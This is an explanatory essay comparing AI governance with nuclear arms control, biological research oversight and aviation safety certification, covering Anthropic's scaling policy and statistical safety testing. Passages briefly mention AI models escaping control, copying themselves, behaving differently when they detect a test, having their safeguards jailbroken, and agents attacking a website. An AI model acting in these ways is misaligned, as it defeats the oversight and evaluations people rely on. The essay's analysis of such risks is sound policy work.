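AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) compares nuclear control to an export cartel. The cartel works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries that have these can refuse to sell them. AI has no input that can be controlled this way. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

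According to Belfield, each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of AI chip production depend on one to three companies. He proposes using that concentration to copy the bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries whose AI regulation had passed an international check could import the most advanced chips.

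Belfield is probably right that a few governments could withhold the best chips at the moment. But Toner's comparison with a bomb that needs less uranium every year applies here too. A chip cartel could slow other countries for a while, but it would also give them a strong reason to build their own chip factories.

Even a perfect cartel could not control finished models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that intelligence agencies can notice reactors and centrifuges crossing a border, whereas an openly released model spreads as a file. Shavit concedes that his system could not stop people from copying a finished model. He wants inspectors to intervene before the model exists, which might work for abilities that no model has yet but is too late for abilities that people can already download.

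Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI because AI is "essentially software-based". That is too strong, because the inspectors Shavit proposes would examine chips, which are as physical as centrifuges. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control who has enough chips to build the most advanced models. Afina and Lewis's point about traces is stronger, because nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a secret training run leaves nothing similar.

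### What an inspector would look for

Klyman and Piliero also think nuclear inspectors have a clearer job than AI inspectors would. A power station can run without using bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from its waste, so either activity is a warning sign. An AI model that helps chemists make drugs may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate mode for this that an inspector could look for.

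The boundary between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than the comparison with AI suggests. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries extract plutonium for peaceful purposes. Robichaud says a country can obey all the rules and still come "a screw's turn" from a weapon. But inspectors can at least measure how enriched the uranium is.

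Robichaud doubts that the line between civil and military use is the important one for AI, since a civilian system that escapes control would also be dangerous. He thinks a deeper problem is that there is no agreement on which AI activities are unsafe. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test and stopped at an agreed score. But governments would first have to agree on the test, and as Heim and Koessler noted, testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

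According to AI Frontiers, the value of AI also grows gradually, while a single crude bomb transforms a country's position. That makes it hard to say how much AI is too much. Superintelligence might be an exception, according to the article, but the idea is unproven. In 2023, OpenAI proposed inspecting only superintelligence, so the argument is stronger against nuclear-style rules for ordinary AI than against that proposal.

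The role of private companies seems a smaller obstacle. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, and they expect companies to look for loopholes. Companies will do so, but many nuclear power companies are also private, and the IAEA deals with them through their governments. Belfield thinks an international system could focus on the five or ten largest AI companies.

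### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear regulation as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused nothing comparable, and Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from it. Robichaud compares AI to nuclear physics in the 1930s, when scientists could see a danger but nobody knew what form it would take.

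A disaster makes ambitious plans easier to propose. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says governments take radical ideas seriously when there is a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis. Both conditions were present when Baruch presented his plan, less than a year after Hiroshima, but the plan failed. The NPT followed 22 years later. Baker attributes the change in attitudes to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which killed far fewer people than the bombings but frightened the leaders of both superpowers. Suppliers tightened their controls after India's nuclear test in 1974, and inspectors gained stronger powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

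Governments can learn from a near miss, although they may do so slowly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at most a near miss of this kind. Robichaud advises against despair if the first AI rules look weak, since the first nuclear rules did too. Klyman and Piliero would begin with promises about behaviour. They suggest that countries could notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs, much as a Cold War agreement required American and Soviet ships to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres.

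### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a different lesson from the Cold War, when the superpowers avoided nuclear war partly because each could destroy the other in return. The paper argues that AI is approaching a similar balance, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage every country from trying.

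A great advantage of this approach is that it requires no signed agreement. It also addresses the fear that one country could lose control of its AI and endanger its rivals too. The proposal includes precautions to keep the balance stable, such as agreeing in advance which provocations lead to which responses, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres.

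Nuclear deterrence is not a very close comparison. A country knows when it is under nuclear attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government has to decide whether a rival is training a model to gain dominance or to improve a chatbot, and the data centre looks the same from outside in both cases. A wrong guess could start a war. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as inspections, but spies collect it instead of invited officials.

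Attacks on nuclear facilities are a closer precedent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Syria did not get the bomb, but ten years after its reactor was bombed, Iraq was close to having one because it had facilities that neither inspectors nor foreign governments had found. An AI developer that expected sabotage would have a similar reason to hide its work.

### Drafts of a treaty

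*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would let countries keep making and using AI chips under monitoring. Until verification technology matures, inspectors would probably have to be on site continuously, or the chips would have to stay switched off. The paper also considers destroying chips, which would lengthen the "breakout time", the period between a group's first attempt at superintelligence and its success, but it favors monitoring so that the world can keep the chips' benefits.

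Another option is lighter checks for sensitive facilities, which would make an AI treaty easier to accept but might look unfair. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar difficulty because it exempted the five nuclear powers from inspection. Those countries volunteered their civilian plants for inspection, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

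Verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. The draft depends on that assumption, which may not hold for later models. If it doesn't, inspectors will need to know what tasks existing models are doing, as well as whether new ones are being trained. Shavit's fingerprints could identify the model on a chip, but not the task it was given.

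Newer proposals rely less on special chips. AI Frontiers, which published the case against the nuclear framework, has since run an article arguing that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

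Auditors could start work much sooner than engineers could redesign and replace the world's chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. But like the IAEA's inspectors before 1991, auditors could check the sites they knew about and would be badly equipped to find any others. Intelligence agencies could find some of these, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but they would have much more trouble finding a project that needed only a few thousand.

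## The comparison with dangerous biological research

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a scarce material, but inspectors in biology would have no equivalent, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of virus from a tiny sample and thousands of ordinary laboratories own the equipment. Knowledge is also part of the hazard. A researcher who only wants to design a better vaccine may publish a way to make a virus more contagious. After publication, other people can repeat the work, and no government can take the method back.

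AI is closer to biology than to uranium in that model weights are easy to copy, methods spread through papers, and dangerous abilities turn up in ordinary commercial research. Unlike an escaped virus, though, a leaked model spreads mostly because people choose to copy it.

### The tools biologists use

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that moved genes between species. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The National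 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

The 2023 pause letter asked AI laboratories for a similar pause, and no leading laboratory stopped. Berg's request was easier to grant because it covered a few kinds of experiment, most of the scientists depended on public money, and they had no product on the market. The Asilomar organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents, not misuse.

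**Biosafety levels** set the precautions inside a laboratory. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than basic hygiene. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella, and adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that might spray droplets. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis, so air must flow into the room and not out of it. Level 4 is for often fatal viruses with no reliable treatment, such as Marburg, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The government manual that defines the levels is only advisory, but they become binding mainly through the terms of research grants and other laws.

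Select-agent registration is one of those laws, and the nearest thing in American biology to a licence. In 1995 an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by post, and Congress responded with rules on transfers. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, it extended the rules to possession. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed organism has to register, let the FBI check everyone with access, admit inspectors, and report any theft, loss or release. Inventories are less useful for detecting theft than they are with plutonium, because someone can take a few cells and leave the vial looking full. Model weights present the same problem, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so security in both fields depends on controlling access.

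Dual-use research review aims to identify research that could produce dangerous knowledge before it is carried out. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that warranted extra review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ more contagious. "Dual-use research of concern" came to mean research whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board, which the government then created.

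Companies that make DNA to order do the **DNA screening**. They compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and ask questions or refuse the order if something looks wrong. Manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. A customer turned away by one company can still try another that doesn't screen.

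Design software makes screening harder because it may propose a sequence that does the same damage as a known toxin but doesn't closely resemble it. The American standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had not appeared.

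In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, as The Decoder reported. Sayash Kapoor, one of the strongest critics of licensing AI models, also signed it, according to a notice of *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to require such screening in February, and Fortune (2026) described the bill as moving slowly.

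People who disagree about AI can agree on screening because it happens where a design has to become a physical object. It therefore helps against harmful advice from any model, including an open-weight one that no regulator can control. It also costs the AI companies nothing. Hacking has no such checkpoint because an attack doesn't require making anything physical.

### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, adapted H5N1 bird flu to pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

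In December the national advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted a year. Officials could not find a workable way to share the missing details only with people who had a good reason to see them. In March the board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*. Fourteen years later, American officials used export law against Fable 5.

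Research oversight worked badly in this case because the board first saw the work after the viruses had been made and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. By then, it could only argue about publication. Reviewing an AI model shortly before its launch is too late in much the same way.

The developer of a closed AI model can limit or withdraw access after release, because customers can use the model without receiving its weights. The board had no such option with scientific papers, since using a paper requires learning what is in it.

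### From review to prohibition

The US government issued its first dual-use research policy in March 2012, in the middle of the dispute. It covered 15 organisms and toxins and seven kinds of outcome. Accidents in 2014 led the government to tighten its controls. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals one at a time. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years.

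The pause withheld federal money but did not forbid the experiments, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued. Most American oversight of biological research still has this limit. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because the leading AI companies don't depend on research grants. A government that wanted to supervise them as it supervises biologists would need something like the select-agent law, which applies to everyone regardless of funding.

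In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy covering both dual-use research and work on potential pandemic viruses. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a germ more dangerous. The order gave them 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took more than fourteen months.

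The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are nearly the same as those of 2012, but the old list of organisms is gone, and a project that fits the definition now loses its funding instead of receiving extra supervision. If a project only might produce such an outcome, a new national board reviews it before the agency decides. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

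Research that officials had already flagged stays suspended until the agencies finish their guidance, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious-disease experts fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the ban and asks its critics for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. That is a fair challenge, but the definition is broad. One of the seven outcomes is a change in which species a virus can infect, and scientists routinely adapt viruses to mice to test treatments. Whether the ban covers such work depends largely on how strictly agencies read the condition about serious harm.

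The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will monitor how AI and biology develop together. Waiting for the laboratory stage makes some sense, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the June 2026 order on frontier models mentions only hacking, so neither policy requires anyone to test what an AI model can do in biology.

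### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise not to make or keep germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms nobody had imagined in 1972, but it is also hard to check. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same tanks can grow either a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty has no routine inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

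One of those five, the Soviet Union, helped negotiate the treaty and expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

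Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would make the same objections. An AI treaty that depended on purpose, such as a ban on models built for cyberwar, would be about as hard to verify as the biological weapons treaty, because the same training can produce a model for attack or defence. Inspectors could at least count chips under an agreement on large training runs.

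Supporters of the convention say it has made germ weapons shameful, and no government now openly claims to have them. This probably discourages some countries from developing them, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, whose leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about how it would train and release models. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on the policy. Anthropic (2023) based it on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. Each level combined a trigger with precautions for storing the model and letting people use it.

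| Level | What triggered it in the 2023 policy | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information that a search engine would not find but that is too unreliable to use | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; protect the weights against opportunistic thieves |
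| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy itself and operate without help | Expert testers must find no risk of catastrophe; protect the weights against criminals and terrorists |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined; Anthropic promised to define its tests before training an ASL-3 model | Left undefined |

Anthropic classed its own 2023 models as ASL-2. To decide whether a model's misuse risk reached ASL-3, it would measure the increase in risk over search engines and textbooks, excluding other companies' language models from the baseline. This avoids approving each model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. For self-copying, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. If Anthropic could not meet the precautions for a level, it would pause training or delay release.

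Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic described the main new safeguard as a set of separate programs that read requests and answers in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed. The safeguards were meant to stop jailbreaks that reliably unlock long stretches of dangerous help, not every jailbreak.

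By then Anthropic had already loosened the scheme. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. Earlier in May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that such plans are voluntary in the United States.

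The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the levels describe only the safeguards the company already has. For more capable models, a list of required controls gives way to a general demand that the developer make a strong argument for safety. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In place of the old promise to pause, there are two situations in which the company would delay a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress:

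- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong case that its own is safe.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and its own are worse.

That leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the careless companies would set the pace and it would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but any competitor can use it too. An April revision added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't commit it to pausing. In return, the company now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades itself on.

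### Known germs and untested models

In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged the main weakness of the comparison, which is that the highest biosafety levels cover germs known to kill people, while the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. A microbiologist who orders tuberculosis bacteria knows which laboratory to use before the package arrives, but an AI developer has to train a model to find out what it can do.

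Measuring the biological risk from AI models has proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

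Proponents can reply that biologists also meet unknown organisms. They start with strict precautions and relax them as they learn more, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Opus 4. This is a good answer as long as the stricter precautions exist. A biologist can leave a suspicious sample in the freezer until a level 4 laboratory has room. But Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible", so there may be no equivalent of a level 4 laboratory for the most dangerous models. A company could also put such a model in storage, but this would be expensive if it had close rivals.

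Biosafety levels also deal only with containment. Anthropic sells access to its models, which nobody does with Marburg virus. Its safeguards, unlike a laboratory's air filters, therefore have to work while strangers keep looking for ways around them.

Training a frontier model is more like gain-of-function research than like handling known germs, because in both cases people deliberately make something more capable without knowing exactly what they will get. The rule to stop and report within 24 hours would carry over fairly well, because it only requires people to recognise the result, not predict it, although recognising it is often harder with a model than with a virus.

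Anthropic says the voluntary levels forced it to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) credits such policies with laying the foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. So although the levels did not last, they helped to spread the idea, borrowed from biology, of matching precautions to danger.

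### Reviewing one's own work

A university that reviews a risky experiment also receives the grant for it, and the researcher is the first to say whether the project is risky. Similarly, an AI company that decides whether its model is safe earns money by releasing it. Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and one other official make the final decision on a risk report. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

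An AI developer that sets its own danger threshold, runs the tests and sells the product is asking for a lot of trust, as Anthropic's record shows. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look safer than it was. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and two weeks later it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic published the changes and said they better reflected the danger it had in mind, and there may be nothing wrong with them.

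Defenders of self-review say that outsiders rarely know enough, while people who work in a laboratory understand its equipment and have a reason to be careful because they would be the first to get infected. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations exist to review reports like its own. It requires a full outside review only when a model could greatly speed up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of the report. The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators may go further.

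The July policy starts to address the conflict in biology while keeping local reviewers. It requires universities to choose reviewers with no stake in the project, and lets the national board audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is harmless. A researcher or university that deliberately makes a false declaration can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The funding agencies set up the national board, which limits its independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review among the options for Congress.

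No federal body audits AI companies' claims in this way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but each company writes its own framework and may change it.

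## The comparison with aviation and other safety-certified industries

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot change them when a new design falls short. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has approved it. These rules deal mostly with accidents, while nuclear and biological controls are largely about people who might do harm on purpose. Aviation is therefore a closer comparison for an AI agent that breaks out of a test than for a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

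Aviation is the most encouraging of the comparisons. Flying was dangerous at first and became very safe as it grew. The newsletter Regroup Playbook counts five billion passengers a year and suggests that aviation may be the best guide for AI, which is already part of daily life in a way that nuclear technology never was.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Certification of a new airliner goes roughly like this:

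1. The FAA publishes design standards that cover everything from the strength of the wings to the emergency exits. At the start of a project it settles with the maker which standards apply, and it adds special conditions for any feature they don't foresee.
2. The maker proposes how it will show that the design meets each standard. It then produces the evidence through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights.
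3. FAA engineers, or company employees whom the FAA has authorised to act for it, check the evidence. If they are satisfied, the agency issues a "type certificate" for the design. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each finished aircraft.
4. Once the aircraft is in service, the maker has to report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. The FAA can order airlines to make repairs, or ground every aircraft of that type.

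This usually takes five to nine years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

Much of the maker's evidence is about what happens when something breaks. In FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on one of the central standards, the worse the result of a failure would be, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
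|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

### One in a billion

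The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last number from the goal that failures of an aircraft's systems should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, each can be allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers cannot verify a failure rate of one per billion hours through test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, they calculate it from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two computers fail in the same hour, and each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate the manufacturer can measure. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the maximum the standard allows.

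Most of the difficulty is with the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one failure in a thousand comes from something that takes out both together, such as a shared power supply, the rate of double failures from that cause alone is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, ten times too high. Hidden failures can raise the rate even more. If mechanics check the second computer only every 1,000 hours and the crew can't tell when it has failed, there is on average about a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main one does, which makes the combined rate about 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times too high.

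The FAA makes manufacturers look for single causes that could produce several failures at once, and remove hidden failures where practical. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also generally wants more evidence than a calculation, because the assumptions behind very small failure probabilities are so uncertain.

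Software doesn't fit this scheme well because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and causes problems whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For complex electronic systems, the FAA relies partly on "development assurance", in which the manufacturer shows that it wrote down what the system should do, checked those requirements, and verified that the finished product meets them.

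This gives some hope to people who want to certify AI, since aviation regulators have already accepted evidence about a development process where they couldn't get a failure rate. But engineers can trace a piece of flight software back to the requirement it fulfils, and they can't do this for any of the billions of numbers in a language model, because training produced those numbers and no engineer chose them.

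### Three million clean trials

If a developer can't reason from the parts, it has to test the whole model. Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident about p after a clean record, the developer asks how large p could be before such a record became less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

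After 100 trials without a failure, a developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

Running three million tests may be practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for agents. If one realistic hacking task costs $100 in computing and staff time, three million of them cost $300 million. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. If 200 million people each ask a model five questions a day, that rate means 1,000 failures every day. This would be a minor problem if the failures were rude answers, but a serious one if they were correct advice on growing a pathogen.

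The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. This is less reasonable for misuse than for accidents, because people who want to misuse a model will search for its weak points and share what they find, whereas bad weather does not get worse because a wing has a weak point. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Even for accidents, a model that detects a test may behave differently afterwards.

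Updates are a further problem. When an airline installs a new kitchen in a plane, engineers can usually work out which other systems it affects. Further training can change a model's behaviour almost anywhere, so strictly speaking the count of trials without a failure has to restart from zero after each update.

AI developers can copy aviation's main safety method, which is to use several layers of protection. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If these errors are independent, only one dangerous request in a million gets through, and the developer can establish each rate with a few thousand trials. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 already worked somewhat like this. But a strange phrasing that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, especially if the filter is another language model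 trained on similar text. Redundant systems that share a power supply have the same problem, but a shared weakness is much harder to find in a neural network than in a wiring diagram. Adding layers is still better than running an enormous test of one model, as long as nobody treats the multiplied figure as proven.

Aviation authorities have not finished their rules even for AI inside aircraft, where its task is narrow and well understood. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European regulator has so far only proposed a framework for "trustworthy AI", and one expert advises flight schools to keep to the framework's lowest level for now. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) uses aviation to argue that existing agencies are the most effective regulators of AI in their own sectors. That is probably true of cockpit software, but the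 FAA has no reason to inspect AI systems used outside aviation, such as chatbots.

### Learning from accidents

Certification helped make flying safe, but the industry also learned from its crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates them. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA, and it has legal powers to obtain evidence. It looks for causes and recommends changes, and its findings on the cause cannot serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

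Pilots and controllers also report mistakes that caused no crash. Since 1976 they have been able to do so confidentially through NASA, which removes the names before the FAA sees the reports. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. According to Regroup Playbook, the international system tries to punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct but not honest mistakes.

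AI has no such investigator. METR examined the attack on Hugging Face, but it has no legal power to demand a company's records. That is unfortunate, because AI incidents should be unusually easy to reconstruct. The agents in that attack left tens of thousands of messages and files, far more than investigators can recover from most wrecks.

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Aviation's confidential reporting would be harder to copy than a deadline. It works partly because a report could have come from any of a very large number of pilots. There are only half a dozen leading AI companies, so a report about a thousand agents attacking a website would reveal its source even with the names removed. Employees would need legal protection more than anonymity.

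Aviation also prepares for systems that fail without warning. In autumn 2026, bad data disrupted American radar and radio links, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. Regroup Playbook reports that more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over the next four hours because controllers had standing procedures for working without the data. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers had no notice. A regulator that may have to withdraw a model quickly should want hospitals and power companies to have practised working without it.

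### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA's rules should have prevented this, since they forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not find out. The company also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

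Some of the people checking Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing employees. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate this work because the agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing, and the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker. But a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had failed to pass important concerns on to the FAA.

Monitoring after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash didn't prevent a second less than five months later. FAA analysts had estimated after the first crash that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Congress tightened the certification law in 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance in 2024, partly to make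 manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to react to failures.

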